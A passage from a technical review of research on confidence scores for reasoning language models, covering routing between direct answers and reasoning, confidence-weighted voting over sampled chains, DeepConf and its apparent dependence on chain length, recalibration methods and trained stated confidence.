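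Scores taken from inside the model preserved accuracy better but saved fewer tokens. One of them, DEER, takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a trial answer. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it kept accuracy within half a point of always reasoning on all four datasets, while saving about 12% of tokens on GSM8K, 5% on MATH-500 and 2–3% on the other two. An entropy score did better on GPQA Diamond, saving 21% of tokens with no loss of accuracy.

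Even these modest savings are optimistic, because Tan and colleagues chose the thresholds for the internal scores by hand after seeing the results. Some of the apparent accuracy gains also mean little, since the 6.7 points that several methods gained on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, are only one or two questions.

Even when told that it had already finished thinking, the largest model often started reasoning again in its answer. On AIME 2025 it wrote an average of 13,933 tokens in this direct mode, compared with 11,155 when it reasoned normally, so a gate that chose the direct mode would not have saved tokens on average. One remedy is to read the option probabilities before the model writes anything.

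### Larger tests in 2026

Ding, Yang and Liu (2026), in *ThinkJev*, did this with four Qwen models on 8,359 test questions, each with a fixed list of options. Qwen3.5-27B answered 62.2% correctly when responding directly and 82.7% after reasoning. They averaged the direct score over several orders of the options to make it less sensitive to order, then set the threshold on separate labelled questions, allowing a loss of one point.

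To reach 81.6%, the gate needed to trigger reasoning on 62.4% of the questions, and it used 81% of the tokens that reasoning on every question would need. Before the experiment, the researchers had defined success as reasoning on at most 50% of the questions, and none of the four models met that criterion.

The breakdown by task shows the problem that the rearranged formula predicts. On date comparisons, the gate almost always triggered reasoning, and accuracy rose from 35.5% to 99.0%. On requests to a customer-service system, direct answers were 95.5% accurate, and the gate triggered reasoning on only 9.8% of requests. But it also triggered reasoning on 97.8% of chess puzzles, where accuracy rose only from 40.4% to 45.8%. The model's low confidence on chess was justified, but reasoning fixed few of the mistakes. For three of the four models, asking whether the question could be decided at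 a glance ranked questions better than the confidence score did.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Decision Models*, report a better result. They fine-tuned three models to choose an option without reasoning, and sent a question to the original model for reasoning when the log-probabilities of the top two options were close. On the datasets they used during development, this recovered a median of 92% of the accuracy gain from reasoning with 27–58% of its tokens. Sending the same share of questions at random recovered only 20–35%. The fine-tuning may explain part of the difference from *ThinkJev*, because it taught the models to directly answer some questions that had previously needed reasoning.

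The savings shrank on held-out data. On questions labelled by people, the router needed 52–80% of the tokens, and on newly written decision tasks it scored 2–7 points below always reasoning. Routing can also lower the score when reasoning is the weaker option. On one public benchmark, the fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter model scored 75.7% answering directly, and the original model scored 72.8% with reasoning. Routing between them scored 74.0%.

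### Answering directly with a limit on errors

A direct score may identify some questions that are safe to answer without reasoning, even if it can't identify those where reasoning would correct a wrong answer. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that skips reasoning whenever its top option has a probability of at least 0.9. It answered 39% of 7,800 questions this way, with 96% accuracy.

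A fixed threshold of 0.9 doesn't guarantee any particular error rate on new questions, so Ding and colleagues chose the threshold with a statistical procedure called Learn-then-Test. The procedure starts with the strictest threshold and calculates an upper confidence limit for the error rate among the labelled answers that pass. It then loosens the threshold step by step until that limit first exceeds the target. With 95% probability over the choice of labelled data, the error rate on new questions of the same kind stays below the target.

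With a target error rate of 5%, Qwen3.5-27B could answer 24.5% of the test questions directly, and 3.9% of those answers were wrong. The 4-billion-parameter model could answer only 6.5% directly, and the 9-billion-parameter model none. A 1% target requires about 300 independent labelled examples even if every answer is correct, because $0.99^{n}$ first falls below 0.05 at $n = 299$. None of the three models could answer any questions directly at that target, since a few mistakes among the most confident answers were enough to stop the procedure at the start.

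## Can the scores pick the best of several reasoning chains?

If a model samples 16 reasoning chains for one question, they may end in three different answers, and the system has to return one. It can return the most common answer, or use a confidence score to give some chains more weight than others. A score can work very well for abstention and routing, which compare answers to different questions, and still be no help in choosing between two chains for the same question.

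### Comparing questions and comparing chains

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an imaginary model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. It scores every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05. These scores are perfectly calibrated, and if half the questions are easy, their AUROC is 0.95. But all the chains for a question have the same score, so the score can't help choose among them.

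The usual AUROC hides this because nearly all the pairs it compares come from different questions. If each of $N$ questions has the same number of chains, at most one in $N$ of the pairs made up of a right and a wrong answer comes from a single question. With 500 questions, that is 0.2%. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore count only pairs from the same question:

$$\text{WQD} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_q \sum_{i \in R_q}\sum_{j \in W_q} \mathbb{1}[s_i > s_j]$$

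Here $R_q$ and $W_q$ are the right and wrong chains for question $q$, $s$ is a chain's score, and $M$ is the total number of pairs of one right and one wrong chain for the same question. The paper calls this measure within-question discrimination. The printed formula gives no credit for ties, but the paper reports 52% for a two-valued score that hardly improved selection, so that figure probably counts each tie as half.

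Multiple-choice questions can produce the same gap between the two kinds of ranking. Althoubi considers a model that knows the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance $c$ of guessing right. If its overall accuracy is $a$, then $K = (a-c)/(1-c)$, and no score computed from its output can have an AUROC above

$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

The second term is needed because scores can't distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Google's Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of the four-option GPQA Diamond questions right, which gives a ceiling of 0.735. Under the same assumptions, scores can't help choose among chains for a single question, because either the model knows the answer and all its chains are right, or it guesses and no score can identify the lucky chains.

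Reasoning also makes scores based on the answer's probability harder to use, because after each chain the model can assign a probability close to 1 to that chain's answer, even when the chains disagree.

### Majority voting

The standard method is to sample many chains and return the most common final answer, without using the scores. This works when correct chains agree on an answer and mistaken ones give many different answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains per question, which raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K to 74.4%, from 56.5% for a single chain built from the most likely token at each step.

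They also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the whole output, including the reasoning. The table gives PaLM's accuracy in per cent. SVAMP is another set of arithmetic word problems.

| Method | GSM8K | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 56.5 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| Majority vote | 74.4 | 86.6 | 80.7 |
| Votes weighted by the geometric mean of token probabilities | 74.1 | 86.8 | 80.7 |
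| Votes weighted by the product of token probabilities | 59.9 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Highest average geometric mean per answer | 22.1 | 40.5 | 52.1 |

Weighting by the geometric mean made almost no difference. Weighting by the product made the results worse, probably because products of many probabilities differ so much that one or two chains decide the vote. Dividing each answer's total weight by its number of votes performed worst, because an answer reached once can then beat an answer reached 30 times.

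Wang, Wei and colleagues found that the geometric means were very close to one another and concluded that the model couldn't distinguish well between correct and incorrect solutions. That conclusion doesn't follow, because scores such as 0.90 and 0.88 have nearly the same effect as weights in a vote but could still rank every correct chain above every incorrect one.

### Weighting votes by confidence

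Taubenfeld and colleagues made such small differences count by passing the scores for each question through a softmax:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

The system adds up the weights $w_i$ of the chains that reach each answer and returns the answer with the largest total. At a temperature $T$ of 0.02, a chain that scores 0.90 has 2.7 times the weight of one that scores 0.88. A very high temperature gives every chain the same weight, as in a majority vote, while a very low one gives almost all the weight to the highest-scoring chain.

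Weighting each chain's vote by its confidence score is meant to reduce the number of chains needed. If there are two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, an unweighted majority vote needs about 40 chains to reach 90% accuracy. Taubenfeld and colleagues calculate that fewer than ten would be enough if correct answers had twice the weight of incorrect ones. That assumption is optimistic, because weights that reliable would identify the correct answers without a vote.

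They tested nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 123 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH, the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro and a set of varied reasoning tasks. They sampled 30 chains per question and compared four scores, using a tenth of the data to choose a temperature for each model and score. The table gives averages over all models and datasets. They calculated ECE after a separate temperature adjustment for calibration.

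| Score | Within-question discrimination | ECE | Chains a majority vote needs to match 10 weighted ones | Relative gain in accuracy with 10 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 52.2% | 0.005 | 11.1 | 0.2% |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 0.046 | 14.4 | 0.4% |
| Geometric mean over chain and answer | 59.0% | 0.090 | 14.6 | 0.8% |
| Verification score | 62.3% | 0.030 | 18.6 | 1.1% |

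The four scores ranked in the same order for usefulness in voting as for within-question discrimination, which is how well a score separates correct from incorrect chains for the same question. The best-calibrated score was the least useful. The verification score was the most useful, even though the model gave its verdict straight after the chain and the scores were so close together that they needed a softmax with a low temperature. Ten chains weighted by verification score were worth 18.6 ordinary votes with the softmax and 14.8 without it. Scores can therefore still rank chains usefully after reasoning has pushed them close together.

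The gain in accuracy is small. A relative improvement of 1.1% raises an accuracy of 70% to about 70.8%. The saving in chains looks much larger because each extra chain in a majority vote adds less accuracy than the one before, so majority voting takes many more chains to gain that last fraction of a point.

Two doctoral students also looked for signs of poor reasoning in 90 responses, without seeing the scores or the correct answers. They found such signs in 67% of the responses with low relative confidence and 33% of those with high relative confidence. Low scores were correlated with missing calculations and with answers that weren't among the options, but not strongly with deliberation between several options. All the responses came from questions on which weighted and plain voting gave different answers, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary responses.

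Althoubi found no significant benefit from weighting. That study compared seven kinds of weighted vote with a majority vote for eight models (counting Qwen3 with and without reasoning separately) on five benchmarks, using eight chains per question. Weighting did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the 280 combinations after correction for the number of tests. Even before correction, only five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

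But the tests had little chance of finding an improvement. The weighted and plain votes agreed on 98.5% of decisions, leaving only 1,010 disagreements, fewer than four per combination. Even if four disagreements all favoured weighting, a one-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.06. Where the votes differed, the weighted one was right 56.3% of the time and the plain one at most 43.7%, a gain of about 0.2 percentage points over all decisions. Althoubi's results are compatible with a small benefit like the one Taubenfeld and colleagues measured on much larger datasets, but they suggest that weighting matters little when most votes are already decided.

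Althoubi also fitted a linear combination of six signals to predict whether an answer was right. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on the answer's log-probability was 0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on. At 32 billion parameters, the weight was negative in both modes. Althoubi takes the change in sign at 8B to mean that a higher answer probability predicts mistakes once the model reasons. But each weight measures a signal's effect only when the other five, including agreement and chain length, stay the same. The answer's probability could therefore have a negative weight and still, taken alone, be higher for correct answers.

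### DeepConf: scoring the chain by its weakest stretch

If the answer's probability is close to 1 after every chain, the tokens of the chain itself may be more informative. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, developed a method called DeepConf that uses them. At each position $i$ it takes the $k$ most likely next tokens and computes

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_i(j)$$

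where $P_i(j)$ is the probability of the $j$-th most likely token. The value is high when the model is sure of the next token, because the other candidates then have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.3, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.7. In practice $k$ is larger, for example 20.

An average over the whole chain could hide a short stretch where the reasoning broke down, so DeepConf averages the token confidence over a sliding window, usually 2,048 tokens long, and scores the chain by its lowest average. One variant uses the mean of the lowest tenth of the window averages, and another, called tail confidence, uses the average over the last 2,048 tokens. DeepConf keeps the highest-scoring 10% or 90% of the chains, then takes a vote weighted by the same scores.

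The table shows percentage accuracy on two mathematics competitions, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, with 512 chains per problem. DeepSeek-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model and competition | Majority vote | Votes weighted by mean confidence | Top 10% by tail confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
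| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 80.1 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Across all 14 combinations of model and test set in the main results, weighting votes by mean confidence again changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points compared with a plain vote. The large changes came from discarding chains. Keeping only the top tenth by tail confidence raised accuracy in 11 of the 14 combinations and lowered it in three. This filter fails when the model is most confident in a wrong line of reasoning, because it then removes the chains that could have outvoted the wrong answer. Fu, Wang and colleagues suggest keeping 90% of chains as the safer choice, but that setting rarely improves much on a plain vote.

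These competitions have 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The largest gain, 14.3 points, is about four problems. The researchers repeated each experiment 64 times, but always with the same problems and the same pool of chains, so the repetitions don't show how the method would do on other problems.

DeepConf can also stop weak chains before they finish. It first completes 16 chains and sets a threshold from their lowest window averages, then cuts off any new chain whose current average falls below that threshold. It stops sampling once one answer has at least 95% of the total vote weight. In its stricter setting, DeepConf used 44–85% fewer tokens than always running 512 chains, and accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +7.8 points. Part of that saving comes from stopping sampling early, which a system could also do using plain vote counts.

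### PiCSAR: the probability of the chain plus that of the answer

Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, drop the vote and return the answer of the single highest-scoring chain. For a question $x$, a chain $r$ and an answer $y$, the score is

$$\log p(r \mid x) + \log p(y \mid r, x)$$

The first term is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the chain. To get the second, the system gives the model the finished chain in a separate prompt, requests only the answer, and reads the probability the model assigns to the answer the chain reached.

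With six chains per question, PiCSAR beat a majority vote in 19 of 21 comparisons on models trained to reason. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output rose from 47.8% to 61.1% on AIME 2024 and from 44.8% to 52.4% on GPQA Diamond. Gains on easier problems were mostly a point or two, and the same model's accuracy fell by 1.3 points on GSM8K.

The majority-vote baseline may be weak in the experiments on ordinary models. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, a majority vote over six chains scored 46.3%, while a single chain made by choosing the most likely token at each step scored at least 50%. Wang, Wei and colleagues had found consistent gains from voting, although they used 40 chains.

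Of the two terms, the chain's log-probability contributes much more than the answer's. When Leang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, accuracy was 53.1% with the chain's term alone, 49.3% with the answer's alone, and 53.3% with both. On three other datasets, adding the answer's term to the chain's improved this model's accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.7 points. These small gains would make sense if the chain has already pushed the answer's probability close to 1, because the answer's log-probability is then close to zero in every case.

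Leang and colleagues also had other models, including much smaller ones, compute the answer term, and accuracy hardly changed. They take this as evidence that the term measures how well the chain supports its conclusion, whichever model computes it. But accuracy would also hardly change if the term had little influence on which chain is chosen.

Another of their analyses splits Llama's MATH-500 chains at the median of each term. Accuracy was 71.7% when both terms were high, 62.2% when only the chain term was high, 39.0% when only the answer term was high, and 31.6% when neither was. The medians were calculated across all questions, so much of this pattern may come from easy questions having short, predictable solutions. The analysis doesn't show that the score can choose well between two chains for the same question.

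A sum of log-probabilities also favours short chains. At an average of −0.1 per token, a 300-token chain scores −30 and a 400-token chain −40, a gap far larger than most differences in the answer term. Llama's highest-ranked chains averaged 16 sentences and its lowest-ranked ones 65. Leang and colleagues consider favouring concise reasoning an advantage, but they also tested a version that divides the first term by the chain's length. With six chains, this change lowered Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 from 53.3% to 51.5%, still well above the majority vote.

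The paper reports that the length-adjusted version won half of 40 comparisons. That count is unreliable because four of the version's eight results for Llama 3.1 70B exactly match those for Qwen3-8B, including the standard errors. This looks like a copying mistake.

### Is the confidence score just chain length?

DeepConf averages over tokens, so it doesn't directly penalise length. But Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, found that DeepConf's score mostly measured chain length. Mallappa sampled 8,000 chains from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, 16 for each of 200 MATH-500 and 300 GSM8K problems.

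Mallappa computed AUROC within each problem that had both right and wrong answers, then averaged over problems, so differences in difficulty between problems don't affect the result. The audit also left out chains that hit the limit of 8,192 tokens without answering, which would have been easy to identify as failures. To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line that predicts the score from the logarithm of the chain's length and computed the AUROC of the residuals.

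| Score | AUROC, MATH-500 | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Chain length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf, lowest window average | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| DeepConf with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

On MATH-500, choosing the shorter chain was better than choosing the one with the higher DeepConf score, by 0.130 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.257). On GSM8K, the two methods were about equal. After controlling for length, DeepConf performed at chance on both datasets.

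In this last result, the score added no detectable information beyond chain length, though it may still have been informative on its own. If a flawed approach makes a chain longer and lowers its confidence score, controlling for length also removes the part of the confidence signal that came from the flaw. Either way, length is the more practical choice for a developer, because counting tokens is simpler than recording 20 probabilities for each token.

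Fu, Wang and colleagues had a more direct explanation for why low confidence marks bad chains. They observed that confidence drops sharply around words such as "wait" and "however", and argued that these interruptions lead to later errors. Mallappa found the same drop, followed by a recovery over about 50 tokens, but the drop and recovery had the same shape in right and wrong chains. Wrong chains on MATH-500 contained slightly more of these words, 6.7 per thousand tokens compared with 5.8 in right chains.

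Mallappa also looked for information that length doesn't explain. Wrong chains had relatively more rapid fluctuation in confidence from one token to the next. A score based on this fluctuation still had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both benchmarks after the effect of length was removed, but adding it to length did not improve the ranking.

### Why the lowest average falls as a chain gets longer

A longer chain has more windows, so its lowest window average has more chances to be low. Suppose the averages of separate windows are normally distributed with the same mean and a standard deviation of $\sigma_w$. The expected minimum is the mean itself with one window, $0.56\,\sigma_w$ below the mean with two, and $1.03\,\sigma_w$ below it with four. A chain of 8,192 tokens would therefore score lower on average than one of 2,048 tokens, even if the model were equally confident throughout both.

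The size of this effect depends on how confidence varies from token to token. If each token's confidence were independent of the others, averaging over 2,048 of them would divide the standard deviation by $\sqrt{2048}$, or about 45. The difference between one window and four would be only 0.02 of a single token's standard deviation. But real confidence stays above or below its usual level for long stretches, and a moving average preserves most of this slow drift. If the window averages had half the standard deviation of single tokens, the difference would be 0.5, more than 20 times as large.

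Mallappa tested this explanation within individual chains. In MATH-500 chains, the lowest window average was 0.74 lower over the first 6,144 tokens than over the first 2,048. Shuffling the token confidences of the same chains, which keeps the values but destroys the drift, reduced this drop to 0.15. Artificial signals with the same pattern of slow and fast variation but otherwise random timing produced a drop of 1.10. Drift alone can therefore produce the drop without any breakdown in the reasoning.

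This explanation fits GSM8K less well. Three quarters of the answered chains there were shorter than the window, so their score was their mean confidence rather than a minimum over several windows. That mean also fell with length. Something else must connect length and confidence, perhaps that the model writes more when its confidence in each step is lower.

### How far the audit reaches

The audit covers one small model and two benchmarks on which selection could improve little on the majority vote. Only 31 of the 200 MATH-500 problems had both right and wrong answers, so the interval for DeepConf with length removed is wide, from 0.37 to 0.61. The majority vote was right on 92.0% of these 200 problems and at least one chain was right on 92.5%, so perfect selection would have corrected only one more problem. GSM8K had more room for improvement, with 91.0% for the vote and 98.0% for perfect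 selection. Keeping only the best-scoring GSM8K chains gave between 87.7% and 93.3%, depending on the score and the share of chains kept, and no score consistently improved the vote.

DeepConf's largest gains came from larger models and harder problems, with 512 chains to filter instead of 16. Mallappa accepts that the method may work better under those conditions. But Fu, Wang and colleagues mainly compared DeepConf with a majority vote, so we can't tell from their results whether keeping the shortest tenth of the chains would have worked as well.

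For early stopping, Mallappa compared DeepConf's window-based rule with sampling fewer chains. On MATH-500, at 70% of the full compute, sampling fewer chains gave 90.8% accuracy and DeepConf's rule gave 88.7%. On GSM8K, with moderate compute, all the confidence-based stopping rules were within 0.6 points of sampling fewer chains. Stopping every chain at a fixed length was much worse, because it removed long chains that would have reached the right answer. Preferring shorter chains therefore works only for ranking finished chains.

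Other methods use the confidence signal across the whole chain instead of only its lowest point. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) summarises each chain by features such as the slope of its uncertainty, and predicts whether the answer is right with an AUROC of up to 0.807 on GSM8K and a set of logic problems. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives its predictor only the sequence of DeepConf-style values, without the question, the text or the answer. The predictor therefore can't use clues from the wording, but it could still use the chain's length, so Mallappa's check is relevant here too.

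### Length as a signal in its own right

Longer chains also tend to be wrong more often across questions. On four benchmarks in *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong chain was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, although the lengths of right and wrong chains overlapped heavily. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested length as a confidence score for six reasoning models built on Qwen2.5, using ten datasets and three prompts. The average AUROC for length was within two or three points (on a scale of 100) of the average for confidence stated in words. For the larger models, putting the two signals on the same scale and adding them gave the best result in 110 of 120 cases.

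Devic and colleagues found that length was a weak signal for the ordinary Qwen2.5 models, so they concluded that training to reason creates the signal. Althoubi's results contradict this. On MATH-500, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for models trained to reason and 0.878 for the others, and the highest value, 0.929, belonged to a Gemma model with no such training. Althoubi attributes the difference between the two studies to the type of question. Devic and colleagues used mainly knowledge and multiple-choice questions. In Althoubi's results, the AUROC of length was between 0.757 and 0.965 when the mathematics problems were open-ended. On multiple-choice questions, where answers vary less in length, it was only 0.521 to 0.798.

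Althoubi also warns that length transfers badly between benchmarks. For all eight models, length's AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500.

The high values on mathematics are probably due in large part to difficulty, because hard problems need more steps and also lead to more mistakes. Devic and colleagues report that the signal remains after adjusting for difficulty, and Mallappa's comparisons within problems show this more directly. But Mallappa's 0.715 on MATH-500 is well below the 0.838 to 0.929 that Althoubi found on that benchmark. The models differ, so the gap only roughly indicates how much of the signal comes from differences between questions and how much from differences between chains for the same question.

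Signals that appear to measure something else can also reflect length. Devic and colleagues found that counting tokens at which the model was very unsure what to write next, often words such as "maybe" and "wait", worked about as well as measuring length. They consider these tokens a key reason why length is informative. Althoubi counted similar expressions of doubt for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 and found an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after removing the effect of length. A longer chain has room for more of these expressions. Neither result shows whether doubt makes chains longer or longer chains merely contain more words of doubt.

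## How can a usable confidence score be recovered from a model that reasons?

An operator with a few dozen labelled answers can usually correct an overconfident score, but ranking the answers better requires information the score doesn't contain. Researchers have looked for that information in the rest of the reasoning chain, inside the network, and in the confidence that models state in words.

### What recalibration can and can't repair

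To correct overconfidence, temperature scaling raises the softmax temperature $t$ above 1. Platt scaling instead adjusts a single score $s$ on the log-odds scale:

$$s' = \sigma\!\left(a\,\log\frac{s}{1-s} + b\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability, and one chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit the labelled answers. For a score with only two outcomes, such as "yes" and "no", temperature scaling is the special case with $a = 1/t$ and $b = 0$.

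If $a$ is positive, the answers stay in the same order, as they do under any strictly increasing function of a single score, so AUROC and PRR don't change.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions after reasoning. It gives 60 answers a score of 0.999, and 48 of them are right. It gives the other 40 a score of 0.996, and 20 are right.

| Treatment | Higher group | Lower group | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
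| Raw scores | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Platt scaling with $a = 1$, $b = -5.5$ | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Raw scores after rounding | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Rounding, then recalibration | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Platt scaling removes the calibration error by subtracting 5.5 from the log-odds of every score. The operator now knows that answers in the lower group are right only about half the time, which helps in setting a threshold. But 12 of the 60 answers in the higher group are still wrong, and the operator can't use the score to tell them from the other 48.

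The last two rows show what happens if a service rounds log-probabilities to two decimals. The logarithms of 0.999 and 0.996 are about −0.001 and −0.004, which both round to zero, so every answer appears to have a probability of 1. A calibrator can then only give every answer the same score, 0.68. Extra decimals help, but even with four, every probability above 0.99995 still becomes 1.

Some recalibration methods can change the order of the scores. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function, so it can turn different scores into ties. With more than two options, temperature scaling also uses the probabilities of the options the model rejected. For example, if one question has two options with probabilities of 0.58 and 0.42, and another has one option at 0.60 and four at 0.10 each, a temperature of 2 changes the top probabilities to 0.54 and 0.38, which reverses their order. After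 reasoning, however, the rejected options often have almost no probability left for temperature scaling to use.

### How well it works on arithmetic

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested recalibration on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models reasoned through problems from GSM8K, SVAMP and GSMHard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. Llama 3.1 8B solved only 35% of the GSMHard problems, but the average probability of its answer tokens was about 0.97, which gave an ECE of 0.622. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.091 and isotonic regression to 0.064. Fifty labelled examples were enough for a large improvement.

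For the two Qwen3 models, the ECE of the raw answer scores matched the error rate to within 0.001 on all three datasets, so the scores were almost exactly 1 whether the answer was right or wrong. Isotonic regression cut the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE on GSMHard from 0.190 to 0.034, but giving every answer a score of 0.81, the model's accuracy, would have cut it at least as much.

Recalibration can reduce ECE by moving the scores closer together, as it did for the verification scores of a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On GSM8K, Platt scaling reduced their ECE from 0.315 to 0.016, with $a = 0.054$ and $b = 0.46$. If these values apply to the log-odds, as in the formula above, raw scores of 0.5 and 0.999 become 0.61 and 0.70. The model was right 65% of the time, so the new scores add little information beyond its overall accuracy.

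A correction also has to match the model and the questions. Settings from GSM8K improved calibration on GSMHard, but for Llama, settings from GSMHard raised ECE on GSM8K by about 0.2. Applying Qwen3-4B's temperature of 3.9 to Llama's answers on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE by 0.658, to 0.824. Llama's accuracy was also 0.824, so nearly all its scores must have fallen close to zero, probably because such a high temperature spreads the probability over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

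### Scoring the whole chain

Ma and colleagues also compared scores from the answer's tokens with scores from the whole output, including the reasoning. The whole-output score requires no extra computation. The table gives the ECE of the raw scores for three of the models, where each score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy (%) | ECE, answer only | ECE, whole output |
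|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 82.4 | 0.165 | 0.117 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSMHard | 35.0 | 0.615 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SVAMP | 82.0 | 0.175 | 0.035 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GSMHard | 25.8 | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | GSM8K | 95.8 | 0.042 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | SVAMP | 97.2 | 0.028 | 0.033 |

The whole-output score had the lower ECE in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, and in all 15 when the researchers used the arithmetic mean instead. The exception, in the last row of the table, contradicts the paper's statement that whole-output scores were better in every case.

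Much of this improvement may be a coincidence. Words in ordinary prose are less predictable than a final answer, so their average probability is lower, which brings an overconfident model's score closer to its accuracy. The accuracy and ECE of Llama 3.1 8B imply that its arithmetic mean over the whole output was between 0.77 and 0.88 on GSM8K and at most 0.81 on GSMHard. The score therefore fell by at most 7 points, while accuracy fell by 47. The score was well calibrated on GSM8K because the model's accuracy there happened to be close to the average probability it usually assigns to the words it writes.

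The scores do contain some information about individual answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the average token probability tended to rise through chains that ended in right answers and fall through those that ended in wrong ones. Ma and colleagues conclude that many small differences add up over the chain. However, they evaluate the scores by ECE, worst-bin error and the Brier score, so they don't show how well the scores rank answers. Mallappa found that DeepConf mostly measured chain length, which is a reason to check whether these scores do too.

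### Verification and dropout

Two other methods in the same study use extra computation after the chain. The ordinary verification score requires the model to process the question and its whole response again. Ma and colleagues instead added the true-or-false question to the end of the original response, so the model could reuse its earlier computation. This cut extra tokens by 88%, and ECE was as good or better in 10 of 15 cases. The change makes it practical to compute a verification score after a long chain, though such scores can still be extreme.

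The other method, Monte Carlo dropout, keeps the chain fixed and recomputes the answer's probabilities several times while randomly disabling small parts of the network. If $P_t$ is the distribution in run $t$ and $\bar P$ is the average over $T$ runs, the disagreement between runs is

$$H(\bar P) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(P_t)$$

Subtracting this from 1 gives the confidence score. About five runs were enough for a stable estimate. On GSMHard, this score had the lowest ECE of the six raw scores for all five models (0.152 for Llama 3.1 8B).

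But the result depends heavily on how much of the network one disables. On a small GSM8K sample, raising the dropout rate from 10% to 15% increased Llama's ECE from 0.159 to 0.510. Ma and colleagues chose the rate for each model and dataset using 100 labelled examples. This is a form of recalibration, so a fairer comparison is with recalibrated answer scores. After isotonic regression, those scores had a lower ECE than dropout on GSMHard for four of the five models. Dropout also misses disagreement between chains, because every run uses the same chain.

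### Asking before and after reasoning

A model could also learn to state a useful confidence. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to write an estimate of the chance that they will solve the question before the reasoning chain, and an estimate of the chance that their answer is right after giving it.

During training, the model attempts each question $N$ times. If $c_i$ is 1 when attempt $i$ is right and 0 otherwise, the targets for the two estimates are

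$$t_{\text{before}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j, \qquad t_{\text{after}} = c_i$$

The reward for each estimate $p$ is $1 - (p - t)^2$, and the model also receives rewards for right answers and the correct format.

A squared-error reward is highest on average when the model states the expected value of its target. Before reasoning, a single outcome $c_i$ and the success rate have the same expected value, so the success rate is simply a less noisy target. After reasoning, the choice matters more. If the second estimate had to predict the success rate, its best value would be

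$$\frac{1}{N}\,P(\text{right} \mid \text{this answer}) + \frac{N-1}{N}\,P(\text{right} \mid \text{the question})$$

With eight attempts, seven eighths of this value would concern answers other than the one the model has given.

The researchers trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods trained under the same conditions. The table gives results on 1,000 further problems. For methods that produce two estimates, it uses the one made after reasoning.

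| When the model states its confidence, and the target | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After, no reward for calibration | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| Before only, success rate | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| After only, own outcome | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| After only, success rate | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| After only, mixture of both | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
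| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

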